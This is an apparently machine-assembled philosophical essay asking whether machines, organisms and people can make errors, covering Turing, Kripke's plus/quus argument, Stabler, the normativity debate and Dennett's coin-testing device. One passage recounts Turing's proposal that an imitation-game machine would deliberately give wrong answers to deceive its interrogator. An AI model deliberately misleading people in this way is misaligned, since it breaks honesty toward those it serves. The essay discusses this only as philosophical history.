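# Can a learned system make errors? Normative and statistical standards of correctness for machines, organisms and people

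## The difference between a mistaken output and an unusual one

An error, in the everyday sense, is an output that fails some standard, such as a wrong sum, a misspelled word or a false statement. Statisticians and engineers also use the word for the distance between a value and some reference value. People easily confuse the two senses because wrong outputs are often unusual ones. Philosophers of mind and language have long asked what makes something capable of making a mistake. They once asked this mainly about people, animals and simple machines, but now also ask it about learned systems, which are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules written by a programmer.

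A standard of correctness is whatever sorts a system's outputs into right and wrong. An output is atypical if it is rare for the system, or for systems of its kind. These distinctions differ because some right outputs are typical and others atypical, and the same is true of wrong outputs.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common | A watch shows the correct time | A watch that runs five minutes fast shows the wrong time all day, every day |
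| Rare | A calendar watch shows 29 February in a leap year | A good watch skips two hours after a fall |

How often a reading occurs determines its row in this table but not its column. To tell the fast watch from the good one, you also need to know the time. Whether a reading is rare depends on what you compare it with. The fast watch's reading is normal for that watch but unusual among watches. If every watch in a town ran five minutes fast, the reading would be normal by both comparisons, and it would be less obvious that it was wrong, because the town might have its own time, as towns did before the railways. But if every calculator gave 54 for 7 × 8, few people would say that 7 × 8 was therefore 54.

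### Why a planet off its path has not erred

In each of these five cases, something departs from what people expect of it. A pocket calculator shows 54 for 7 × 8. A planet appears away from where astronomers calculated it would be. A heart quivers when it should pump. A person adding up a bill forgets to carry a one. A neural network, the kind of learned system behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, labels a photograph of a fox "cat".

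Most people will readily say that the calculator and the person got it wrong. They will also say that something is wrong with the heart, even though nobody designed hearts. Rarity is not their reason, since an endurance athlete's resting heart may beat forty times a minute, which is unusual but healthy. People disagree about the network, but hardly anyone thinks that a planet can make a mistake.

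William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers worked out its orbit from the theory of gravity. Over the following decades, the planet was sometimes ahead of its calculated position and sometimes behind it, which Scientific American (2025) calls "misbehaving". The word is a figure of speech, since the planet had made no mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in September 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune less than a degree from that spot.

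The same strategy then failed with Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with the calculations. Astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist, and the orbit was not satisfactorily explained until Einstein's general relativity. The fault lay in a background assumption in the case of Uranus, but in the theory itself in the case of Mercury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the story to show that a failed prediction does not by itself settle which of the astronomers' beliefs is wrong. In both cases, though, the error was attributed to those beliefs and not to the planet's motion.

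Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) founded the modern study of action, gave the example of a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys (quoted in full in Frost (2012), *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*). If the man's list has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective's record has "butter" on it and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. The words on the two pieces of paper may be identical, and so may the mismatch, but the correction differs. In the summary in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective alters his list and the shopper alters the contents of his basket. An astronomer's table of predicted positions is like the detective's record, so if Uranus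 is not where the table puts it, the mistake is in the table.

Many philosophers have built theories of "direction of fit" on a passage from Anscombe. In these theories, beliefs ought to fit the world, and the world ought to fit desires and intentions. Frost thinks this symmetry is an illusion and reads Anscombe as describing standards of correctness, which are truth (or knowledge) for a belief and success for an action. On either reading, a mismatch is a mistake only if someone or something is answerable for it.

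Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) draws a related distinction between rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", and laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person can be conscious of a rule of conduct and act on it, while a law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to his body. Both apply to people. If a driver goes through a red light, the driver is at fault and the rule stands, but if someone pinches a man and he makes no sound, the supposed law was false. The planet is an easy case because only laws of behaviour apply to planets, so an exception can only count against the law.

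That verdict depends on a belief about what planets are. Some ancient Stoics held that the planets move by their own reason, so they could sensibly have asked whether a planet had made a mistake. Hardly anyone believes this now, but people disagree about whether neural networks are the kind of thing that can make mistakes.

### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing's paper proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing discussed the objection that "machines cannot make mistakes", and first asked, "Are they any the worse for that?" He then considered a more sympathetic reading, that the interrogator could identify the machine by setting it arithmetic problems because it would never get one wrong. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes calculated to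 confuse the interrogator.

Turing had already given an example, without comment, earlier in the paper. In a specimen dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* points out that the right answer is 105721 and suggests that Turing probably didn't make the error by accident. Adding the columns correctly but forgetting to carry the one from the tens to the hundreds gives the wrong figure, and people often make this kind of slip. If a machine gave that answer on purpose, it would be false as arithmetic but a good move in the imitation game. Turing noted that a real fault in such a machine would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake. Giving the correct sum after half a second could also be a mistake by the standard of the game.

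Turing thought the objection came from confusing two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault, such as a stuck key on the calculator, makes the machine do something other than what it was designed to do. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", which Turing called mathematical fictions. An abstract machine consists only of the rules for what it does, so by definition it cannot make errors of functioning. Turing agreed that machines can never make mistakes in that sense.

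An error of conclusion is a false output, and it can come from a machine that is working perfectly. Turing gave the example of a machine that types "0 = 1" over and over. It belongs in the common-and-wrong cell of the table because all its outputs are both typical and false. His more serious example was a machine that draws general conclusions from observed cases, which he called scientific induction. We should expect any such method to produce false conclusions occasionally, however well the machine runs. Turing had earlier given a human example, remarking that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Nothing need be wrong with the children for them to reach this false conclusion, since they are generalising from what they have met.

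This seems enough to answer the objection as Turing found it. But errors of conclusion can arise only when the machine's output signals have some meaning, a condition he passed over quickly. A press that prints "0 = 1" repeatedly across wallpaper has not got its arithmetic wrong, though its marks could be identical to those from Turing's machine. The difference is that people read the machine's marks as equations, and Turing did not ask whether the meaning could have any other source. He came closest in the next paragraph of the paper, where he allowed that a machine's work can be about something, at any rate in the eyes of those who use the machine.

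Turing's first kind of error, malfunction, requires a design, which makes the heart a difficult case. Fibrillation looks like a clear malfunction, but if malfunction means departing from what a designer intended, an evolved heart cannot malfunction, because it had no designer. A heart also makes no statements that could be false, so it seems unable to go wrong in either of Turing's ways. Yet cardiologists regularly treat hearts that have gone wrong. Either Turing's list is incomplete or "design" has to cover more than engineers' plans.

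In 1950 a "computer" could still be a person who calculated for a living, and Turing explained digital computers by comparing them with human ones. The human computer follows fixed rules from a book and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". In the machine, a part called the control is built so that the instructions are necessarily carried out in the right order. A clerk who lacks the authority to deviate can still do so, and will then have done something wrong, whereas a machine in working order does not deviate. Frost starts from a similar contrast, observing that atoms, rocks and pistons make no mistakes and that mistakes seem to go together with minds like ours. But pistons do crack, and engines fail when they do, so Frost must mean something narrower by "mistake" than Turing's error of functioning.

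### What "error" means in machine learning

A neural network is a long calculation divided among many small units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results, usually applies a simple fixed function to the total, and passes the outcome to other units. The network as a whole takes in numbers that encode a photograph or a sentence and outputs numbers that represent an answer. Large networks have billions of weights, which nobody sets by hand. They typically start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them.

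Each training example pairs an input with a target, the output that counts as correct for that input during training. The training program runs the input through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this cycle a vast number of times with more examples.

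A language model's targets come from ordinary text. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, and the target is the item that came next in the document. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that item, which is about 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. If a careless writer typed "The capital of France is Lyon", the target after "is" is "Lyon", and that training step raises the probability of "Lyon" and lowers the probability of "Paris". A model trained only in this way is called a base model. Companies usually train it further, using human or automated judgements of its answers as the standard in place of the next word.

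The simplest version of the procedure needs only one unit and one weight. Textbooks call it the delta rule:

change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input

The learning rate scales the size of the step. If the input is 1, the weight is 0.7 and we leave out the fixed function, the output is 0.7. With a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the "error" is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03, to 0.73. On the next pass with the same input, the output is 0.73, the error is 0.27, and the weight rises by 0.027. Each pass removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the output gradually approaches 1.

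If the target changes to 0 and everything else stays the same, the output is still 0.7, but the "error" is now −0.7. The weight falls by 0.07, to 0.63, and further passes lower the output towards 0.

The loss for this rule is half the square of the gap between target and output. It falls from 0.045 to about 0.036 in the first case and from 0.245 to about 0.198 in the second, so training is going well in both. The unit, the input and the first output were the same in both cases. Only the target differed; it came from outside the unit, and the calculation uses it whether or not it is correct. If 1 stands for "cat" and a labeller has marked a photograph of a fox with a 1 by mistake, the error is still 0.3 and the weight still goes up.

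In machine learning, "error" means the difference between an output and its target or, over a whole set of test questions, the share of answers that differ from an answer key. The usage comes from statistics, where an error is also the difference between a value and a reference value. A network that matches all its targets has zero error, even if every target is false. This sense of the word is also of little use after training, because a question typed into a finished chatbot normally has no target answer. People who still say that the chatbot got it wrong must have some other standard in mind.

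Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion helps up to a point. If a memory chip fails and corrupts some of the weights, that is an error of functioning. If every multiplication goes through as specified and the network calls a fox a cat, whether it has done "otherwise than it was designed to do" depends on what the design was. It has failed if the engineers designed it to recognise cats, but it may have worked as designed if they built it to reach a low loss on a set of labelled photographs. Turing wanted to allow for machines that work although their builders cannot properly describe how, because the builders' method was "largely experimental". That is a fair description of a trained network, since its designers specify the training in detail but few of the individual answers. An error of conclusion is easier to find, because the animal is not a cat, provided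 that the output means "cat". It has that meaning because the engineers and labellers decided that 1 should stand for cats.

The same doubt can come up about a child. Roth (2003) describes his toddler daughter showing him that she could count. She counted the objects in front of her correctly but then kept going, pointing again and again at the same things while the number went up. Roth calls this a mistake, and as counting it plainly was one. If she thought she was reciting numbers and pointing, she may have done it without error. Her father had a standard for her performance, but it is harder to say whether she had the same one, or any, and her behaviour up to the last object would have looked the same either way. For the child, as for the calculator, the heart and the network, we need to find out where the standard that makes an output wrong and not merely unusual comes from, and whether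 the system has that standard itself or other people only apply it from outside.

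## Kripke's argument that behaviour does not settle what counts as a mistake

Suppose someone finds a box with number keys and a window. When they enter 14 and 23, the window shows 37. When they enter 27 and 35, it shows 52, where a working calculator would show 62. In the units column, 7 and 5 make 12, and the box displays the 2 but doesn't carry the 1 to the tens. The box drops every carry, whereas the sum in Turing's dialogue was missing only one.

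Most people would say that the box adds badly, but it also performs a different operation, digit-by-digit addition, without error. This means adding each column separately and keeping only the last digit of each total. Cipher clerks have used it to combine a message written in numbers with a secret key. For a clerk doing that job, 52 is the right result, and 62 would garble the message.

Counting the box's correct answers doesn't settle how often it makes mistakes. There are 10,000 ways to enter two numbers from 0 to 99, and the box gives the ordinary sum for 3,025 of them, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits produce no carry and both columns have to avoid one. So the box is wrong about 70 per cent of the time if it is meant to add, and never wrong if it is meant to add digit by digit without carrying. Further tests don't settle the question either, because an adder that always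 drops the carry and a perfect digit-by-digit adder give exactly the same outputs and differ only in which of those outputs are mistakes.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke asked a similar question about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he presented the argument as Ludwig Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke" and had an imaginary sceptic make it.

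Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. The sceptic replies that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that 57 is only an illustration, since for anyone there is some number larger than any they have dealt with.

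The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he doubts that you meant the sum by "plus". He grants you perfect recall of everything you did and everything that went through your mind. He even concedes that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, he says, some fact about you must make it false, and he wants to know which. That fact would have to make it true that you meant plus, and it would also have to show why you ought to answer 125.

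The sceptic can also reinterpret any method you say you learned for adding. Suppose your method for adding x and y is to count out x marbles, count out y more, push the heaps together and count the lot. The sceptic says that by "count" you could have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 when a heap comes from joining two others, one of which has 57 or more items. If you explain "count" by some further procedure, he can reinterpret the words of that one too. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis*, applies the same argument to the elementary steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To "scan" a symbol might mean to "squan" it, where squanning differs from scanning only if the symbol is 57.

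The regress would stop if some state of mind needed no interpretation. Perhaps the fact that a person means addition by "plus" is basic, not made up of simpler facts. Kripke allowed that this might be irrefutable but called it desperate, because a finite mind would have to contain something that covers infinitely many sums, and nobody can say how. Boghossian nevertheless reaches a view of this sort in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), on which facts about meaning are real but don't reduce to other facts. This may be the right view of people, but it is hard to see how it could apply to the box, which gives no sign of having such a state.

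### Why dispositions do not settle it

A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, including circumstances that never arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On a dispositional theory of meaning, you mean addition by "plus" if you would give the sum when asked. Had someone asked you for 68 + 57 last year, you would have said 125, so you didn't mean quus. As an answer to the example with 57 in it this is very good, and Kripke spent much of his effort on showing that it fails as a general answer. (His book ends by appealing to the speaker's community, which is a different kind of reply.)

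One of Kripke's objections is that a person's dispositions, like their past behaviour, are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before reaching the last digit. Kripke defines another function, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls skaddition. It gives the sum of any two numbers small enough for a person to be disposed to add them, and 5 for every other pair. Everything the person did or would have done fits skaddition as well as addition.

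The dispositional theorist can appeal to ideal conditions and say that you would give the sum of enormous numbers if you had a bigger brain and lived long enough. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person with extra brain matter would do. They might go insane, or start quadding. The theorist could say instead that you would give the sum if you had the means to carry out your intentions about large numbers. That is probably true, but only if we assume that you intend to add, and that intention is what the theory set out to explain.

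Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, finds the same problem in linguistics. Followers of Noam Chomsky hold that speakers unconsciously know a grammar and that, other things being equal, they understand expressions in line with it. Balcarras compares the ordinary grammar of a language with a "bent" one. They match for every expression of fewer than 100,000 words, but in the bent grammar some longer string of nouns means the same as "the cat". Nobody could take in that string, so no speaker would understand it in line with either grammar. If "other things being equal" excuses the failure to fit the ordinary grammar, it also excuses the failure to fit the bent one.

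Kripke's objection from error does not depend on enormous numbers, and it is more damaging when applied to machines. People are disposed to make mistakes, some of them systematic. Take someone who always answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say that this person means addition and keeps getting it wrong. But if the function they mean is whichever one matches the answers they would give, then they mean some other function and get it right every time. On the same theory, the box is doing digit-by-digit addition and cannot be making a mistake. No answer a system is disposed to give can be wrong, because the disposition to give it is what makes it correct.

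A better theory would count only some dispositions, perhaps those a person has when sober and paying attention. Several philosophers have built such theories, but all of them need a principle that leads from the chosen dispositions to a meaning, and the sceptic can question that principle too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) describes the worry that if one principle assigns addition to "plus" on the basis of your dispositions, another assigns quaddition on the basis of the same dispositions, and the dispositions do not favour either.

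Kripke's remaining objection is that what someone should do does not follow from a description of what they will do. If you meant addition by "plus", you ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57, even if you are tired and would say 115. Your dispositions make 115 the likely answer, but they don't determine whether it is correct. Kripke thought that almost all the objections to dispositional theories came down to this one. That is doubtful, because the objection from error seems to work without it.

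### The machine that fell from the sky

Kripke had already applied the argument to machines in a long footnote to the book. He developed it in a lecture, "Lessons on Functionalism and Automata", which the Saul Kripke Center lists as an address to a Wittgenstein symposium in Kirchberg-am-Wechsel, Austria, on 23 August 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, worked from a transcript and reports that Kripke was speaking for himself in the lecture, no longer on Wittgenstein's behalf. The lecture's target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a program. A mechanical adder and an electronic adder both carry a one, the first by turning a gear and the second with a pulse. Perhaps believing or meaning something likewise depends on the program a brain runs, not on what the brain is made of.

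This requires a fact about which program a physical object is running. Kripke began with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if it reads the digits from right to left, because it only has to remember whether to carry a one. (The box lacks even that much memory.) It cannot multiply every pair of numbers, however long, because the amount it would have to remember grows with their length. So if multiplying means giving the product for every pair of numbers, nothing with a fixed memory multiplies, including brains. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and can multiply, but Kripke remarked that "Turing program" would be a better name because it is abstract. Any physical version runs out of memory, sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down permanently.

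Burgess illustrates the difficulty with "nultiplication". To nultiply two numbers is to give their product if they are below some enormous number N, and zero otherwise. He suggests a power of ten safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. N would need to be much greater than that number, because encryption software routinely multiplies numbers hundreds of digits long, but no machine could reach an N with more *digits* than there are particles. With such an N, nobody could ever distinguish a multiplier from a nultiplier by its outputs.

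One might object that a multiplier would give the product if nothing went wrong. Burgess regards Kripke's answer to this objection as the most crucial point in the lecture. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, so "is malfunctioning" does not describe an object in the way that "is hot" does, and physicists stopped talking about what objects are supposed to do four hundred years ago. In physical terms, we can say only that an object is malfunctioning *considered as* an implementation of some particular program. The same box is malfunctioning considered as an adder and working perfectly considered as a digit-by-digit adder. Once we name the program, an engineer can find out whether the box departs from it, but cannot determine by measurement which program we should name.

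Burgess notes that, strictly, malfunction also depends on how we read the object's states as states of the program. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for 1, but "or" if high stands for 0. If a part sticks, the output could be wrong on one reading and right on the other, depending on the function we expected.

Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes this result as circular, since we have to set aside a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but we have to know the function to tell which events are breakdowns. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, concludes that a machine with a stuck gear may be working correctly under some eccentric program, in which case a gear that ran freely would be the malfunction.

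Several readers who commented on Feser's post, some of them with a background in computing, thought this was plainly false because anyone who understands the machine can open it up and see how it works. They have a point. Someone who opened the box would see that nothing connects the units column to the tens, and could predict 52 for 27 + 35 without pressing a key. They could also rule out quus with its cut-off at 57, since a quadder would need a part that compares each number with 57 and the box has none. A person's past sums are compatible with far more functions than a wiring diagram is.

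But looking inside shows only that there is no connection, not whether one is missing or was never meant to be there. A torn end of wire would suggest that it was missing, but only as a clue to how somebody had once built the box. Another commenter on the same post mentioned the fuse, which people design to burn out. A fuse that melts in a surge has worked, even though the wire beside it would have failed if it had melted in the same surge.

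Ordinary computers are very similar to the box. One commenter remarked that they all quadd at the level of basic machine instructions, since each has a largest number it can handle. An eight-bit register, for example, holds numbers up to 255. If a program adds 200 and 100 in it, the result is 44, because the register has no room for the last carry. Programmers know about this and sometimes rely on it, so 44 is the correct output for the register, though it would be the wrong total on a shop till.

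A machine malfunctions only relative to a program, which we rarely notice because we usually know what its makers had in mind. Kripke brought this out by imagining a machine that fell from the sky. *Computational Implementation* (2016) observes that a computational model serves mainly as a blueprint for building something in computer science, and mainly as a hypothesis about an existing creature in psychology. If a machine doesn't match its blueprint, the builders correct the machine, as Anscombe's shopper would correct his basket to match his list. If it doesn't match a hypothesis, the investigators correct the hypothesis, as the detective recording the shopper's purchases would correct his own list. Whoever finds the fallen machine has only hypotheses to go on. Suppose the finder guesses that it adds, and it then shows 52 for 27 + 35. The finder could call this a fault, but has no more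 reason to do so than astronomers had to blame Uranus for departing from its predicted orbit.

Kripke's real interest was in the brain, which no human designed. Burgess adds that even belief in a divine designer wouldn't help unless the designer had told us which program he intended.

### Stabler's reply

If Buechner's circle is real, it is hard to see what justifies engineers and psychologists in saying, as they often do, what a system computes. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the standard account of computing escapes the circle with "a very minor and natural elaboration". On the standard account, a code pairs physical states of the machine with inputs and outputs, and the machine computes a function if its causal workings take it from the state for each input to the state for the function's value. No real machine does this for every input for ever,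 so the account must also cover limits and breakdowns. A natural addition is that the machine *would* reach the right state if it kept operating under normal conditions for long enough.

This is circular only if we have to mention the function to specify the normal conditions. For the box, we can specify a supply of five volts, a temperature between 10 and 30 degrees and no change in any of the parts, without referring to arithmetic. Under those conditions the box would show 52 for 27 and 35, so it computes digit-by-digit addition. If a dip in the voltage made it show 51, we could call that a departure from the function it computes without having assumed which function that is. Stabler therefore seems to be right about inputs that the box has room for. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, warns that unless someone solves Kripke's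 problem we may never know what computers are. That looks too pessimistic if all we want is an accurate account of what a given machine does under stated conditions.

Inputs too large for the machine's storage are harder. To decide whether it multiplies or nultiplies, we have to imagine it with more storage and specify what that storage would be like. This is less hopeless for a machine than for a brain, because the box consists of identical columns and we know what it would do with another hundred of them. Kripke's sceptic could still ask why the new columns should resemble the old ones. A common answer is that addition is a more natural function than its rivals. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis reply that they don't mean a human measure. They think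 reality has its own natural divisions, and that a word refers to whichever one is closest to our imprecise use of it. Burgess says he can respond only with an incredulous stare. Even if this view is true, it helps only against functions like quus. It doesn't rule out digit-by-digit addition, which is at least as simple as ordinary addition and fits the box's outputs better.

The larger problem with Stabler's reply is that it doesn't settle what counts as a mistake. Suppose the box left its factory with a wire missing. If normal conditions are those in which its parts stay as they are, it is a perfect digit-by-digit adder. If they include wiring that matches the factory's drawing, it is a defective adder. We can state either set of conditions in purely physical terms, and Stabler's account then gives a definite answer without circularity. But the physical facts don't determine which set is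 normal. If we always define normal conditions by the parts as they are, only temporary disturbances such as the dip in the voltage can produce errors, and permanent defects cannot. Anyone who had bought the box would still consider the missing wire a bad connection that causes errors. Stabler's account can describe what the box computes, but it doesn't refute Kripke's claim about malfunction.

### Whether being incorrect means breaking an obligation

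Kripke took it for granted that if you mean addition by "plus", you *ought* to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Boghossian gives what has become the standard argument for this. If the word "green" means green, then it applies correctly only to green things. The fact that the word has a meaning therefore implies what he calls "a whole set of normative truths" about how a speaker should use it.

Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that "green" applies correctly only to green things, but deny that anything follows about what anyone ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the dispute, they think "correct" here only sorts uses of the word into two kinds, such as the true and the false. On their view, someone who calls a red apple green has said something false, but it doesn't follow that they have done anything they shouldn't.

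The supposed obligation is also hard to state. If you ought to apply "green" to a thing whenever it is green, you ought to apply it to every green thing, which nobody could do. Some defenders therefore say only that you *may* apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green. Defenders and opponents also disagree about the liar, who uses "green" falsely because he knows exactly what it means. Defenders say that he breaks an obligation of language, though a minor one that weightier reasons can override. Opponents see only the ordinary reasons against lying. They also compare facts about meaning with facts about the weather. Rain gives you a reason to take an umbrella if you want to stay dry, but nobody concludes that rain is normative. Likewise, the meaning of "green" gives you a reason to use it for green things if you want people to understand you.

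The opponents seem to be right, at least in rejecting the direct step from "correct" to "ought". Sorting uses of a word into correct and incorrect need not oblige anyone to prefer the correct ones, just as sorting whole numbers into even and odd does not oblige anyone to prefer the even ones. The dispute may matter less than its intensity suggests, though. Boghossian himself calls the normativity of meaning "simply a new name" for the fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use, and nobody in the dispute denies that fact.

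If Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss are right, Kripke can't reject dispositional theories simply because they describe what speakers are disposed to do without prescribing what they ought to do. Either way, his objection from error stands, because a theory on which nobody could ever misapply "green" would be a bad theory of what "green" means even if there were no obligations. His objection that dispositions are finite doesn't depend on obligations either.

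Whether correctness implies obligation matters more for machines than for people. If an output were incorrect only when its producer ought not to have given it, calculators could hardly produce any incorrect outputs. Turing's human computer can fail in a duty, but a calculator has no duties. Any duty to repair it or warn the next user belongs to its owner. This difficulty disappears if correctness only sorts outputs into correct and incorrect, since 52 is then an incorrect answer to 27 + 35 whether or not anyone was obliged to answer 62.

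But different functions sort the same outputs into right and wrong answers differently. The answer 52 is wrong by ordinary addition but right by digit-by-digit addition, and we could define a function that made any output of any machine correct. So to say that the box has made a mistake, and not merely that its output fails one of the countless standards we could apply, we need a reason for judging this box by addition, and neither its outputs nor its wiring gives us one.

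## The view that a machine's standard comes from its makers and users

The most obvious reason to judge the box by addition is that somebody made it to add, or bought it to add with. If a pocket calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, it is wrong because people built it to add and use it to add. 5 is the right answer for quaddition, but nobody designs, sells or buys calculators for quadding.

On this view, a machine malfunctions only relative to a program, as Kripke argued, and people's purposes determine which program that is. If the makers meant the box to add, its missing wire is a defect. But if a cipher clerk buys the box because it drops every carry, a repairer who solders in the wire breaks it. Error is also distinct from rarity on this view, because a wrong product would still be wrong for people who bought calculators to multiply, even if every calculator showed it.

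Makers and users can want different things from a machine. According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), some philosophers hold that the designers' intentions determine an artefact's function, and others that its users' practices and goals do. On either view, not every intention or use gives an artefact a function. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) give the example of a telephone used as a doorstop. If it does the job badly, it isn't a malfunctioning doorstop, because neither its designer nor common usage made it a doorstop. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, holds that people can give a thing the function of computing something only if it, or a properly working thing of its kind, can compute it. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, illustrates this with a rock, which can become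 a paperweight but cannot acquire the function of running Minecraft, whatever its owner intends.

### A coin machine moves to Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) described an American-made coin-testing device for drinks machines. He called it a two-bitser, after the American slang for a quarter. When a US quarter drops in, the device goes into a physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. Some worthless metal slugs also put it into Q. The laws of physics explain both responses equally well, so physically the device is as much a quarter-or-slug detector as a quarter detector. Dennett thinks that accepting a slug is a mistake only because of the shared intention of the people who design, build, own and use the device.

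Now someone installs the device in Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck these coins from the same stock as US quarters, and a coin dealer told Dennett that vending machines could not tell the two apart if the balboa was dated between 1966 and 1984. In the United States, the device made a mistake whenever it accepted a quarter-balboa. In Panama it is supposed to accept quarter-balboas, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed and it responds to each coin as before.

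Dennett also asked about the first balboa to go in. It might be a correct detection, or it might be one last error by an American device. His answer, which he shares with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, depends on how the device got there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, even the first acceptance is correct. It makes no difference if the device has a counter that nobody reset after ten years of American service. (In Dennett's text the counter stands at 1,435,792 and the first Panamanian coin turns it over to 1,436,793, which is 1,000 too many. Readers will blame the author or the typist and not the counter, because they know what he wanted a counter for.)

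Dennett says that if the device went to Panama by mistake, its debut "would mean nothing", though somebody might soon notice that it was useful and start using it. This is less convincing, because being in the wrong country does not change the purpose for which the factory made the device. One could as reasonably say that it is still a quarter detector and makes a mistake with every balboa until somebody adopts it.

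### A program that adds when it should multiply

Several people may contribute to a computer program, and each may be trying to get something different right. Floridi and colleagues describe a short program for calculating factorials. The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. The program returns 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the result of running itself on the next number down. One fault they mention is adding instead of multiplying. With that change, the program returns 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16 for the numbers from 0 to 5, instead of the correct 1, 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120.

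The faulty program correctly solves a different problem. It gives the largest number of pieces a pancake can be divided into with a given number of straight cuts, so 16 is the right answer for someone who wants to know about five cuts.

Piccinini calls a computer's error a miscomputation. Dewhurst (2020) quotes Piccinini's definition in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*: a system miscomputes if it "fails to follow every step of the procedure it's supposed to follow" through to the correct output. Piccinini lists five standards by which we might judge the system: the designer's intentions, the designer's blueprint, the machine as actually built, correct programming and correct use. The answer 16 could result from a failure to meet any of several of these standards. The programmer may have typed a plus sign where the algorithm had a multiplication sign. Or the algorithm may have had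 the plus sign and the programmer copied it faithfully, so the code matches the blueprint but not what the designer wanted. Or the code may be correct, but a damaged circuit adds when it should multiply.

Incorrect use is harder to identify. If someone enters −1 into the correct program, it calls itself on −2, then −3, and never reaches 0, until the computer runs out of memory. The programmer may say that the user was foolish to ask for the factorial of −1. But the specification that Floridi and colleagues give is "to obtain the factorial of an integer", and −1 is an integer, so the user could fairly blame the specification.

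Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify errors by the level of design at which they arise. For the factorial program, the levels from top to bottom are the specification, the mathematical function, the algorithm, the code and the hardware. Someone diagnosing the 16 compares each level with the level above it until two do not match. Fresco and Primiero keep Turing's errors of functioning and contrast them with errors of design, which they trace to whoever produced the system. The typed plus sign is an error of design, and the damaged circuit produces an error of functioning. This scheme is useful to anyone who has to fix the program, but it works only if somebody intended something at every level.

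Every copy of the faulty program gives 16 for 5. Floridi and colleagues say that a particular artefact dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect of things of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of the same model miss as often. Since no copy of a program does worse than the rest, they conclude that software cannot dysfunction, and that what people call malfunctioning software is badly designed. But a buyer who wanted factorials could justifiably expect 120, however many copies give 16. The program is as good as other copies of its version but useless as a factorial program. Piccinini's limit on functions leads to the same problem. No copy of the program can compute factorials, so it can have that function only if we count it among factorial programs in general, and only the programmer's intention places it in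 that group.

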